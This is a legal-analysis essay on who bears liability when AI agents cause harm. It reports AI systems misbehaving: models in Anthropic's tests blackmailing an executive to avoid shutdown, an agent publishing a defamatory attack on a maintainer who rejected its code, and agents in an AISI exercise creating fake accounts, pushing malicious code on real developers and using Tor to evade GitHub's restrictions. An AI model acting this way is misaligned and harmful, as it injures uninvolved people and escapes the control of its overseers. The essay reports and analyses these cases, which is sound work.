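Extortion requires more than recklessness. US federal law punishes someone who, "with intent to extort" money or another thing of value, sends a threat to damage a person's reputation. English law defines blackmail as an unwarranted demand with menaces, made with a view to gain or with intent to cause loss. In 2025 Anthropic tested whether AI agents would make such demands without being asked.

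In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, each model played "Alex", an agent that read a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval. It could learn from the emails that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was about to have it shut down and replaced, and that he was having an affair. In the main version, its instructions also told it to serve American interests, a goal the company was abandoning. Anthropic ran 16 models 100 times each and counted the runs in which a model used the affair to try to stop the shutdown.

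| Model | Blackmail with a conflicting goal and a threat of replacement | Blackmail with a threat of replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

No model attempted blackmail when there was neither a threat nor a conflict. Salib (2025) wrote in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* that essentially every model was willing to try it. That is right only if "willing" includes models that tried it rarely or only after the prompt was changed.

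The rates do not predict how often this would happen in a real office, because Anthropic wrote the emails so that blackmail seemed the only way out. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind and that nobody senior was available to overrule him. The researchers also repeatedly revised the scenario to make two of Anthropic's own models misbehave more.

The models may also have treated the scenario as a test. In one variant, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was being evaluated. Across 500 runs, the model blackmailed Johnson in 55.1% of those where the conclusion in its written reasoning was that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where the conclusion was that it was a test. This suggests that the artificial scenario did not inflate the results, but Anthropic cautioned that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces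 its behaviour.

The same caution applies to using the reasoning as evidence of intent in a prosecution. Grok 3 Beta described the blackmail option as "risky and unethical" before choosing it. If a person had written that in a notebook, it would be strong evidence of a guilty mind. But extortion laws apply to people and companies, and in Anthropic's scenario no human wanted the threat. The company that deployed Alex had given it only a harmless goal, and Johnson was one of the company's own executives.

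Johnson would have a better claim for negligence. Anthropic advised caution about giving models access to sensitive information with little human oversight. Since June 2025, a deployer that let such an agent read private email and write to anyone could hardly claim that nobody had warned of the danger. Telling the agent not to use personal affairs as leverage would be a weak defence, because a similar instruction only reduced Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. Email software that held every message for approval would have stopped the threat from reaching him.

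Later models did much better on this test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that its Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have never blackmailed anyone in it. In an earlier experiment, training on examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios lowered the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%, but adding explanations of the model's values and ethics to those examples lowered it to 3%. Training on ordinary ethical advice to users worked as well with far less data. *Narration-of-Thought* (Cooper and Velásquez, 2026) describes a small version of the blackmail scenario run on newer models from three companies. Those models also refused to blackmail, and Cooper and Velásquez concluded that researchers need harder and less public scenarios.

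A perfect score on a well-known test is limited evidence of how a model will behave in other situations. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it had trained on scenarios similar to the test, hardly ever attempted blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which newer models secretly changed code and helped users commit fraud. In court, a deployer could cite the better scores as a reason for trusting a recent model, but the scores would not help a deployer that had kept an old model running.

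When Anthropic published the blackmail results, it knew of no such behavior outside tests. Lynch and colleagues later cited a real case in which an AI agent published an attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

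## The agent that attacked a software maintainer: operator, developer or nobody?

Scott Shambaugh is a real engineer, unlike the fictional executive in Anthropic's blackmail tests. In February 2026 he rejected code from an AI agent, and the agent published an article attacking his character. The person running the agent said nothing for six days, then spoke up without giving a name.

### The rejected code

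Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. His work includes deciding which changes to accept from outsiders. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of his four posts on the incident, he explains that poor AI-assisted submissions had become so common that the project now required a human who understood the code to take part in every contribution.

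The agent used the name MJ Rathbun on GitHub, the website where matplotlib's volunteers share and discuss code. It ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets an AI agent work unattended on its owner's machine. It proposed a small change that, by its own measurement, made one operation 36% faster. Shambaugh had reserved the task for beginners learning to contribute, and he closed the proposal, noting that the task was for people. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain varied too much between machines to justify the change.

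According to *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), a log on the agent's blog, the agent then searched Shambaugh's record for similar changes he had made, wrote an article accusing him of hypocrisy, published it and posted a link in the matplotlib discussion. The article was about 1,100 words long and called him a prejudiced gatekeeper who felt threatened by AI. Shambaugh says it also presented invented details as fact. The agent later posted an apology, but the article stayed online.

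Some readers believed the agent's article. Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog. The technology news site Ars Technica then covered the story and printed quotations attributed to him that an AI tool had made up. The site withdrew its article, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility, which nobody had yet done for the agent.

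### What the operator had told it to do

The operator came forward in mid-February and called the project a social experiment, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In the statement that Shambaugh published, the operator said the agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and propose the fixes. They had also told it to blog frequently so they could follow its work without receiving messages. When it reported a comment from a maintainer, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

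The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the article before it appeared. The operator also wrote, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". That sentence is almost certainly missing a "not", though a lawyer would want to confirm this. After the agent reported that people were criticising the article, the operator's only guidance was "you should act more professional".

OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a text file named SOUL.md, which serves as its standing instructions. This agent's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to champion free speech and not to "stand down". A section headed "The Only Real Rule" prohibited being an asshole or leaking private information and allowed everything else. The agent could edit the file itself, and the operator said they did not know when some of these lines had appeared.

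Nobody has verified any of this. Shambaugh thought it 75% likely that the agent had acted without direction, 20% likely that the operator had ordered or approved the attack, and 5% likely that a human had pretended to be an AI. Shambaugh's evidence for the first possibility was GitHub records showing that the account had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the article eight hours in. But the operator could have sent the agent messages during that time, and only the operator has the logs. The AI Incident Database lists both the deployer and the language model as unknown.

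### A test that reached real people

A more serious incident in July 2026 had a known operator. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a hacking exercise on simulated networks. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

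AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the runs within about an hour. It told GitHub and the people affected, and acknowledged that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten runs to the company's model. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, quotes Anthropic calling the episode "a serious failure of alignment". Both organisations thus accepted some responsibility, though neither admitted legal liability.

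In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reported simulated reruns in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The model continued the attack in every sample, even though it usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. So an operator who relies on a written rule, or on asking the agent what it thinks is permissible, is not supervising it very effectively.

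### What a claimant would have to prove

In Shambaugh's case, one person both instructed the agent and deployed it. In a company, an employee may instruct the agent while the employer deploys it, and the employer then faces vicarious liability as well as liability for its own choice of safeguards. The table shows what a private person would have to prove in the United States.

| Defendant | Negligence | Defamation |
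|---|---|---|
| User or deployer | Careless instructions, safeguards or supervision, which caused a kind of loss the law compensates | They published a false statement, if only through a careless act, and were at least careless about its truth |
| Developer of the model | It owed a duty to a stranger, took less care than a reasonable developer would, and so caused the loss | The statement counts as the developer's, and somebody there was at least careless |
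| Host of the published text | It had a duty to act and carelessly failed to; Section 230 usually bars the claim | It published the statement with the required fault; Section 230 usually bars the claim |

Shambaugh would have trouble winning a defamation claim against anyone. American law protects opinions that do not imply a false fact, and most of the article speculated about his motives, next to a link that let readers check what he had done. A court would probably treat "insecurity, plain and simple" as opinion. The invented details would support a stronger claim, but he would have to show that he was harmed by those details rather than by the article's rhetoric.

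He could not easily avoid these problems by suing for negligence, because American courts generally do not let claimants use negligence to avoid the limits on defamation claims. Negligence is more useful when an agent does physical damage. If the maintainer in the British incident had accepted the malicious code and it had wiped somebody's files, the owner would not need to prove that anyone had made a false statement. A business that lost only money because its supplier's computers stopped working would have a weaker claim, since many courts do not compensate purely financial loss caused by a stranger.

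### The operator's instructions and silence

The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* provides that a person can publish a statement intentionally or through a negligent act. In Shambaugh's case, the operator told the agent to blog frequently, gave it accounts to do so and read nothing in advance. A court could find this negligent even if the operator never expected an article about a named person, because the agent's work was mostly dealing with named people.

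The operator's best defence is that the attack was hard to foresee. Shambaugh knew of no earlier case outside tests, and the instructions were fairly mild. But Anthropic had published its blackmail results eight months earlier, and anyone who runs a language model should know that it can invent facts. An operator who gives an agent the same freedom after Shambaugh's case has less of an excuse.

A private person has to prove only negligence, so Shambaugh would not have to establish which of his three scenarios was true. Which one was true would matter a great deal if a court treated him as a public figure, because he would then have to prove actual malice. An operator who ordered the article may have known that parts of it were false, but one who never read it probably did not, and the claim would fail.

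SOUL.md could also help a claimant. Either the operator wrote "Don't stand down", which made conflict with maintainers more likely, or the operator let the agent rewrite its own instructions and the agent added the line. The file required the agent to tell its user about any change, so the messages between them should show whether the operator knew. In an American court, if a party deliberately destroys such messages to keep them out of a lawsuit, the jury may be told to assume they were unfavourable to that party.

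The ability to stop the agent matters most after publication. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), somebody wrote a crude remark about a woman on the men's room wall of a California tavern. Her husband phoned to demand its removal, and the bartender replied that he was busy and would get to it eventually. The appeal court held that a jury could find the tavern's owner liable for leaving the remark there. Shambaugh's operator could have removed the article just as easily, but left it up and kept the agent running for six more days. To use that reasoning, Shambaugh would have to show that the operator knew the article was defamatory, not just unpopular. The question of whose knowledge counts, which is so difficult in *Starbuck v. Google*, would not arise, because the same person received the reports and controlled the agent.

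### The developer and the host

Anyone suing a developer would first have to work out which one to sue. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so that none of them could see everything the agent was doing. That developer could then argue that it had no notice of this agent and that a general awareness of misbehaviour is not enough, as the judge held in *Walters v. OpenAI*.

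Shambaugh wrote that ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write such an article when asked through their websites. If that is right, it helps a claimant by showing that a precaution was available. But a request for a protest against discrimination would look more innocent than a request for a smear, and a developer that sees only part of an agent's work is less likely to tell them apart. If the operator had downloaded the model, its developer could not have intervened.

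Shambaugh could also sue the makers of OpenClaw. In their standard SOUL.md, they tell the agent that the file is "yours to evolve", and he could argue that letting an agent change its own instructions without anyone's approval is a design defect. A disclaimer in the software's licence would not bind him, because he never agreed to it. He would still have to persuade a court that free software is a product, and the makers might have little money.

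GitHub hosted the blog, so Section 230 would protect it in the United States, and the EU's weaker rule for hosts might protect it in Europe. In England, section 5 of the Defamation Act 2013 gives websites a defence for statements they did not write. A website can lose that defence if a claimant who cannot identify the author complains and the website does not follow a set procedure. It must contact the author within 48 hours, and remove the post if the author does not reply with a name and address within five days. If the author replies but does not want the claimant to have those details, the post can stay, and the claimant needs a court order to get them.

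This procedure would work well if the operator were absent, since either a person would take responsibility or the article would come down. It would work less well if the agent managed the email account and replied with a plausible false name. GitHub can also act under its own rules, and it helped AISI remove what the agents left behind. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete MJ Rathbun's account because he wanted to preserve a public record.

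### Contracts and insurance

A contract between a deployer and a developer does not limit what an outsider can claim from either of them, but it can determine which of them ultimately pays. OpenAI's terms at the start of 2026 made users responsible for what they put into its services and what came out. They also required business users to indemnify the company, or cover its losses, if somebody sued it over their use. Developers also indemnify business customers, but mainly against copyright and similar claims, so these indemnities would not normally cover a defamed competitor's lawsuit.

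Suppose a furniture shop pays a developer US$500 a month for an AI agent, which falsely posts that a competitor sells stolen goods. The competitor wins US$200,000 from the shop. If the contract limits the developer's liability to the previous year's fees, the shop can recover at most US$6,000, and only if the developer broke the contract. The shop must pay the other US$194,000 itself or claim it from an insurer.

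Until recently, the shop would probably have been insured. Standard American business liability policies cover "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. But Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. One removes cover for injury, property damage and defamation arising from generative AI, and a narrower one removes cover only for personal and advertising injury arising from it. With either exclusion in its policy, the shop would pay the whole US$194,000. The exclusions' definition of generative AI covers systems that are trained on data and create content, so a shop whose chatbot picked from prepared replies would have a good argument that it was still insured.

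Insurers do not have to use these exclusions, and some sell special cover for AI. In 2025 the company Armilla began offering a policy, underwritten at Lloyd's of London, for claims caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected. The policy covers a decline from the tool's earlier performance, so it does not help a business whose agent was unreliable from the start. But an insurer that has to pay for an agent's mistakes has good reason to inspect the agent's safeguards, and may do so more carefully than a customer would.

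A developer that lost a lawsuit over the article about Shambaugh could demand reimbursement from the operator under an indemnity, but it could recover only what the operator can pay. A hobbyist may not have the money, and ordinary American home insurance usually does not cover defamation.

### When nobody can be found

A claimant in the United States may be able to identify who ran MJ Rathbun, because the agent had a GitHub account and used models from commercial providers. The claimant can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court to order those companies to hand over account details and connection records. Shambaugh's statement that finding out whose computer such an agent runs on is impossible in practice is therefore too pessimistic in this case.

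Courts do not always agree to unmask anonymous speakers, because the First Amendment protects anonymous speech. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a politician had to produce enough evidence to support each element of defamation within his control before he could unmask an anonymous critic. Shambaugh might fail that test, since much of the article was opinion. He had told the operator they could contact him anonymously. He later found clues to the operator's location, but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt.

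An operator who tried could hide much better by running a downloaded model on a rented computer and connecting through Tor, a network that conceals where traffic comes from. The agent in the British incident used Tor to get past some of GitHub's restrictions. AISI could trace the agent because it was running on AISI's own system, but the maintainer could not have traced it from the fake accounts alone.

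Without a defendant, the victim bears the loss. Britain deals with a similar problem on its roads through the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which motor insurers fund to compensate people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. That arrangement depends on compulsory insurance, which does not exist for AI agents.

### Identifying agents and their owners

Shambaugh called for rules on identifying AI agents, tracing their owners and making platforms enforce both. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues had already proposed identifiers for individual running copies of an AI system, which could link to information such as its record of past incidents. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has also proposed registering autonomous agents, much as companies register.

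In a simple version, an operator would prove their identity to a registrar and receive a cryptographic credential for the agent. GitHub would check the credential before letting the agent post. Other users would see a registration number, and the registrar would release the operator's name only on a court order. This would not have stopped the agent from writing about Shambaugh, but he could have messaged the operator through the registrar that day, instead of asking on his blog for whoever ran the agent to check on it.

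Groups that already know their members can more easily trace an AI agent to the person behind it. Actuarial Review's *The STEM hero at the front lines of the AI revolution* suggests that if AI agents took actuaries' professional exams, the profession would quickly identify and discipline the agents' creators. GitHub, by contrast, lets almost anyone open an account. Willison (2026) thought MJ Rathbun's contribution was clearly AI-generated, and noticed crab and lobster symbols on the account's profile that pointed to OpenClaw. Other users could therefore tell that MJ Rathbun was software, but not who owned it.

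One objection is the burden on hobbyists and small websites. Shambaugh put the number of personal computers with OpenClaw at hundreds of thousands, and many of their owners are hobbyists. A fee or a lengthy identity check might deter students and volunteers whose agents do harmless work such as fixing spelling mistakes. Small websites would also have to check credentials, which would be harder for them than for a company the size of GitHub.

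Evasion is a bigger problem, because the people most likely to misuse agents are the least likely to register them. An unregistered agent can pose as a human, as the one in the British incident did. To catch such agents, a website would have to check its human users too, which would threaten everyone's anonymity. From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. Its Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012, finding that it had not meaningfully reduced illegal posts and had discouraged lawful speech.

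Some researchers hope to avoid this with "personhood credentials", which would let people prove to a website that they are human without revealing who they are. A person could still lend a credential to an agent, but limiting how many credentials each person can hold would make it harder to create large groups of fake accounts.

Registration is easier to justify for accounts that are openly automated. GitHub's terms already make the human who sets up such an account responsible for its actions, so the platform could require a verified contact for these accounts without checking everyone else. This would do little against a determined attacker, but it would let GitHub contact a careless owner who had left an agent running without reading what it published.

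## Proposals for what should replace the missing intention

A register of AI agents would help a victim find the person to sue, but it would not settle whether the agent's sentences count as that person's statements. Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot can state or promise anything. Legal scholars mostly leave that question open and ask what a claimant should have to prove when nobody meant the words.

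### Can a chatbot assert or promise anything?

Philosophers call asserting, promising and ordering "speech acts" because people do these things with words. The words alone do not determine which act somebody performs. "I'll be there at eight" can be a prediction, a promise or a threat. These uses have the same content but differ in what philosophers call force.

*Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (Nickel, 2013) argues that software can supply the content of speech while its force comes from somebody else. Google Maps can produce directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk that no engineer has ever considered, so the engineers are not their authors. But Nickel thought it absurd to hold a computer accountable for a promise. He compared the software to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour. She chooses the bag and does the talking, but he is responsible for the purchase. On this "proxy"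 view, a company speaks through its machine if law or custom makes the company responsible, and otherwise nobody is responsible. Nickel foresaw that some companies would prefer that nobody be responsible. He imagined an airline whose ticketing software missed a price rise. The airline then disowned the software's agreements because they did not reflect its intentions. Air Canada tried a similar defence about ten years later.

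In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) doubt that chatbots make assertions of their own. They argue that an asserter must produce sentences whose function is to describe the world, and must be open to sanction by others. A model that has only learned to predict text fails the first requirement. One with further training in accuracy may meet it, but still fails the second, because losing credibility is a sanction only if it is bad for the speaker. They imagine a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to report wrong readings. It responds to criticism but has no interests that criticism could harm, and they think the same is true of today's chatbots.

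Williams and Bayne (2024) take a middle position in *Chatting with Bots*, where they call what chatbots do "proto-assertion". Chatbots can defend a statement with reasons and withdraw it when corrected. People also complain about hallucinations in a chatbot's factual answers but not in its short stories, which suggests that they already distinguish its assertions from its fiction. However, it is doubtful whether chatbots have full beliefs or intentions. Williams and Bayne compare them to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when a parent asks what she did today. She has not mastered assertion, but she is doing more than making a noise.

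They also criticise the proxy view. It works for a police department that adopts every traffic fine its system issues, but the company behind a general-purpose chatbot does not endorse each answer. A proxy free to choose its words also seems to make assertions of its own, at least about what its principal thinks, which leaves the original question unanswered. The first criticism fits the difference between Air Canada's customer chatbot and the Hangzhou developer's general assistant. The second matters less in law, since a legal agent can bind a principal with words the agent chose.

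Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, accepts the proxy view for simple purchases. A customer who orders chocolate through Amazon's Alexa has a contract with Amazon. But he imagines a future Alexa that learns from its owner, promises to buy a new product as soon as it goes on sale, and then fails to do so. If Amazon's technicians find nothing wrong with the device, he thinks Amazon has not broken a promise and nobody else can answer for the failure. Because a promise is owed to a particular person, he concludes that either such machines do not really speak or people need a broader idea of responsibility.

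The law does not have to fill that gap in the same way. A court would ask whether Amazon had advertised the function and whether the owner had lost anything by relying on it. In *Moffatt*, the tribunal only had to decide whether the airline had carelessly misinformed a customer. The question would have been the same if a departure board had shown the wrong time, although nobody thinks a departure board asserts anything. In defamation, judges ask how a reader would understand the words. Even in Hangzhou, the court looked for the company's intention, not the chatbot's.

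### Judging conduct instead of intention

Ayres and Balkin propose two substitutes for intention. A court can presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, or it can ask whether the people who designed, deployed or used the program took reasonable care. The company behind an AI program would be liable for careless falsehoods even where a human speaker is liable only for knowing or reckless ones. Where the law already demands more than ordinary care from humans, as it does from financial trustees, the company would have to meet that higher standard.

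This would help Robby Starbuck a great deal, because he would no longer need to find somebody at Google who had read his letters, understood them and could have acted. He could instead use the letters to show that a careful developer would have tested what its models generated about him and added a filter. Mark Walters would still have lost to OpenAI, because he had no evidence of carelessness or harm.

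Users' intentions would still matter. Ayres and Balkin would treat someone who writes a prompt to obtain defamatory material about a public figure, whether or not it is true, as acting with actual malice.

The most serious objection is the concern behind the actual malice rule, that fear of lawsuits suppresses lawful speech. Ayres and Balkin reply that a program has no political liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence. That is true, but its developer can be frightened. They add that readers' interest in information does not protect a human author who has actual malice. But the law does protect one who is merely careless about a public figure, and their proposal would deny developers that protection.

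A better reply is that the standard of care can account for lost information. A filter that stops a chatbot from reporting a senator's real conviction is a poor precaution, so a developer would not be negligent for leaving it out. American courts would still have to accept that the constitutional rule does not protect developers as it protects newspapers, and a legislature cannot decide that for them.

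Companies may also argue that nobody could have foreseen what an AI agent did. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article about personal injuries, argues that courts would misallocate responsibility if they excused a developer just because the harm came about in a new or obscure way. The judges in Hamm reasoned similarly about the clinic's chatbot.

Small deployers would face less risk under a test of reasonable care than under strict liability. Ayres and Balkin would make each company's duty depend on its role. A florist who rents a chatbot cannot retrain the model, but she can test its answers about delivery dates before customers use it, and switch it off if the answers are wrong.

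### Treating a false accusation as a product defect

Nina Brown, a media law scholar at Syracuse University, proposed in *Bots Behaving Badly* (2023) that people defamed by chatbots should rely on product liability. In much of American law, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product was not reasonably safe without it. A claimant therefore has to prove a defect in the design, not anyone's state of mind. Ayres and Balkin also think a language model resembles a badly designed product more than a careless journalist. They would not let a warning excuse a design that reasonable care would have improved.

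Walters could have used this approach to complain that ChatGPT displayed no fixed notice about links. Jake Moffatt could not have used it against the maker of Air Canada's chatbot, because product liability generally covers injury to people and damage to property, not the cost of an air ticket. It doesn't traditionally cover harm to reputation either, so courts or legislators would have to extend it.

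They would also have to decide whether a false sentence can be a product defect. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people picked and ate poisonous mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in the book were not a product, partly because strict liability might deter authors from sharing them. However, a chatbot is software as well as text, and the court had suggested that software might be a product. In Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's death, the judge drew a similar distinction between the app's design and the ideas in the conversations. On that view, a complaint about the missing notice about links concerns the design, but a complaint about a false accusation alone does not.

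American public figures face a further obstacle. In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court did not let a preacher avoid the actual malice rule by suing for emotional distress over a parody. It would probably be just as reluctant to let a politician avoid the rule by suing over a false accusation as a product defect.

Brown's approach burdens small deployers less because liability falls mainly on the developer, which can correct the fault for everyone. A developer facing that liability might suppress true statements too, but the claimant must show a reasonable alternative design and so has to consider what that design would suppress.

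The European Union has adopted part of this approach. Its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software, including AI systems. Claimants do not have to prove fault, and a court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence. But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data not used for work. According to the preamble, purely financial loss does not by itself create liability, and the list does not include harm to reputation. The directive would therefore not help a European passenger in Moffatt's position, or the Munich publishers whom Google's AI Overview linked to a scam. It could help the family of a user who died after a chatbot encouraged suicide.

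Even then, the family might have to show that the software was defective and not just that its words were wrong, because the preamble also excludes information from the definition of a product. The EU's Court of Justice took that view of the older directive in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper whose column on herbal remedies recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Because software now counts as a product while information does not, it is uncertain how courts will treat an AI system that generates the same advice.

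The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022 for claims that depend on fault. It could have covered reputational and financial loss wherever national law compensated them. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but a court could then have presumed that the fault had caused the AI system's output. For most systems, this presumption would have applied only if the causal link was excessively difficult to prove. For personal use, it would have applied only if the person had materially interfered with how the system operated, or had failed to set its operating conditions when required and able to do so. Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer whom an AI agent attacked, could have argued that its operator had done so. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it. For these claims,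 Europeans still rely on national law, such as the German rules that the Munich and Hamm courts applied.

### Making the deployer answer like an employer

The legal scholar Anat Lior proposed in 2020 that people who use AI should be vicariously liable for it, as employers are for their employees. A good reason for some such rule, given by Ayres and Balkin, is that replacing a human agent with an AI one should not reduce anyone's duty.

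An employer's liability, however, depends on the employee having committed a wrong. In *Cantrell v. Forest City Publishing* (1974), a reporter had written a feature containing deliberate falsehoods about a family whose father had died in a bridge collapse. The US Supreme Court upheld the verdict against his publisher because of what the reporter knew, although there was no evidence that anyone else there knew. When software makes up the falsehood, as Claude Opus 5.5 did with the prices it sent a supplier in Andon Labs' simulation, there may be no such knowledge to attribute.

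A court could instead ask whether a human employee would have committed a wrong by doing the same thing. An employee who made up those prices would have been lying, so the deployer would be liable for fraud. The operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh would be liable for the invented details in its article, even if they had never read it, because a human writer would have been at least careless to include them. Shambaugh would still have no claim over the insults.

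This comparison supplies the missing intention by analogy, but American free-speech law limits how far a court can take it. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court barred states from imposing liability for defamation without fault. A careful deployer would argue that a fault no human committed does not count. That argument would be weaker against a fraud claim, because the Constitution does not protect a business's deception of its suppliers.

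The burden on small deployers is the strongest objection outside the United States. A florist with one employee can listen to what the employee tells customers, but her chatbot may repeat an error to hundreds of people overnight. Supporters can reply that the florist chose the software and profits from it, while the person it defamed did neither. She could also insure herself or seek repayment from the developer. That reply is weaker than it was a few years ago, because some insurers now exclude generative AI and many developers cap what they will repay. Courts could reduce the burden by borrowing another part of employment law and limiting liability to the job the deployer gave the software. The florist would then be liable for a false delivery date, but not for a defamatory claim about the mayor that a user had prompted the chatbot to make.

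English law does not currently take this approach, according to the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes statements on how private law applies to new technology. In a January 2026 consultation draft on AI harms, it took the view that AI has no legal personality, so it cannot be liable and nobody can be vicariously liable for it. Victims must therefore rely on contract, or prove that a person or company was at fault or broke a statute. The taskforce's statements do not bind judges, but the High Court adopted its 2019 analysis of cryptocurrency soon after publication.

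The American Law Institute, whose Restatement calls computer programs instruments of their users, began a project on civil liability for AI in 2024 under Mark Geistfeld of New York University. It chose to draft principles for judges and legislators because courts had decided too few cases for it to restate the law.

### A limited legal status

In *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner reject full legal personhood for AI and propose liability rules that depend on how people use it. When an AI agent performs a task for somebody, Beckers and Teubner would let it act as that person's legal agent and make that person strictly liable for its wrongful decisions. This rule goes further than Chopra and White's proposal on agency because it covers wrongs as well as contracts. If people and software work together so closely that nobody can separate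 their contributions, the whole association would be responsible, and its members would share the cost. If many connected systems cause harm that nobody can trace, a fund financed by the industry would pay.

For Claudius, the shopkeeping agent at Anthropic, this approach gives much the same result as apparent authority, and the shop would have to honour an ordinary discount. Shambaugh's case is harder to classify. If the operator and the agent were treated as an association, he would not have to prove which of them wrote "Don't stand down", and he might be able to claim against the developers too. But the parties would then litigate over which regime applied, and a hobbyist could end up sharing liability with companies worth billions. Beckers and Teubner can reply that judges already have to decide whether somebody is an employee, a contractor or a partner.

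In June 2026 a state committee in Delaware, where more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are registered, proposed legislation to test the artificial intelligence company, or AIC, which an AI agent would manage (Spotlight Delaware, 2026). The plan drew wide attention in July after *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) described it. An AIC could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its single owner, called its member, would have to supply enough capital. AICs would operate only in a supervised 30-month programme, and would have to tell the businesses they deal with that they are authorised tests without the state's endorsement.

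Under the draft bill, Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), the company would become a legal person with its own assets, and the AI agent would be its legal agent rather than a legal person itself. The bill also adopts a version of the ascribed intention that Ayres and Balkin recommend. Section 81-103 presumes that an AI agent intended its acts and any consequences that a prudent person would foresee. It also presumes that the company knows whatever the AI agent "possesses, retains, or can derive" from its structure, abilities and training.

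If such a company's chatbot accused Starbuck of a crime, he could argue that the chatbot was able to derive the truth and that the company therefore knew it. This presumption of knowledge would probably not be enough, because *New York Times v. Sullivan* does not allow a state to presume actual malice when the plaintiff is a public figure. The presumption would be more useful to a supplier deceived by invented prices, if courts apply it to fraud claims.

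The bill is less generous to claimants who sue the company's owner. If an AIC has adequate capital, its owner is not liable under agency law, or merely because the company was the owner's instrument. Those are two of the main ways courts could attribute an AI agent's conduct to its deployer. The owner remains liable for using the company for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, and for letting it do business that the owner should have known was outside its stated purpose. Other law can still make owners liable for their own conduct, so a claim for careless supervision may still be possible.

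Suppose an AIC has US$50,000 in cash and no debts, the state requires minimum capital of US$20,000, and a competitor wins US$200,000 from it for defamation. If the owner is shielded, the competitor can collect at most US$50,000. But the bill also requires the owner to keep the company's assets above its liabilities plus the minimum, adding money as needed, and lets creditors enforce that duty. Read literally, this would make the owner contribute just over US$170,000, enough for the company to pay the whole judgment. The shield would then give the owner little protection, so a court might read the duty more narrowly. The legislature should resolve this before anyone relies on either reading.

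TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, thought the shield too generous and poorly justified. James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October to request documents and warned that an inquiry could lead to federal limits on state AI initiatives. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* notes a conflict of interest in the commentary promoting the plan, which came from Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, the official who would run the programme, and John Nay, whose firm leads the partnership developing it.

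Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that autonomous businesses will otherwise move offshore or operate anonymously. They can also point out that deployers may already be able to limit their liability through an ordinary company, without the draft's capital rules, activity log or supervision. This is a fair reply to Baker, but it is a better argument for the supervision than for a shield against agency law.

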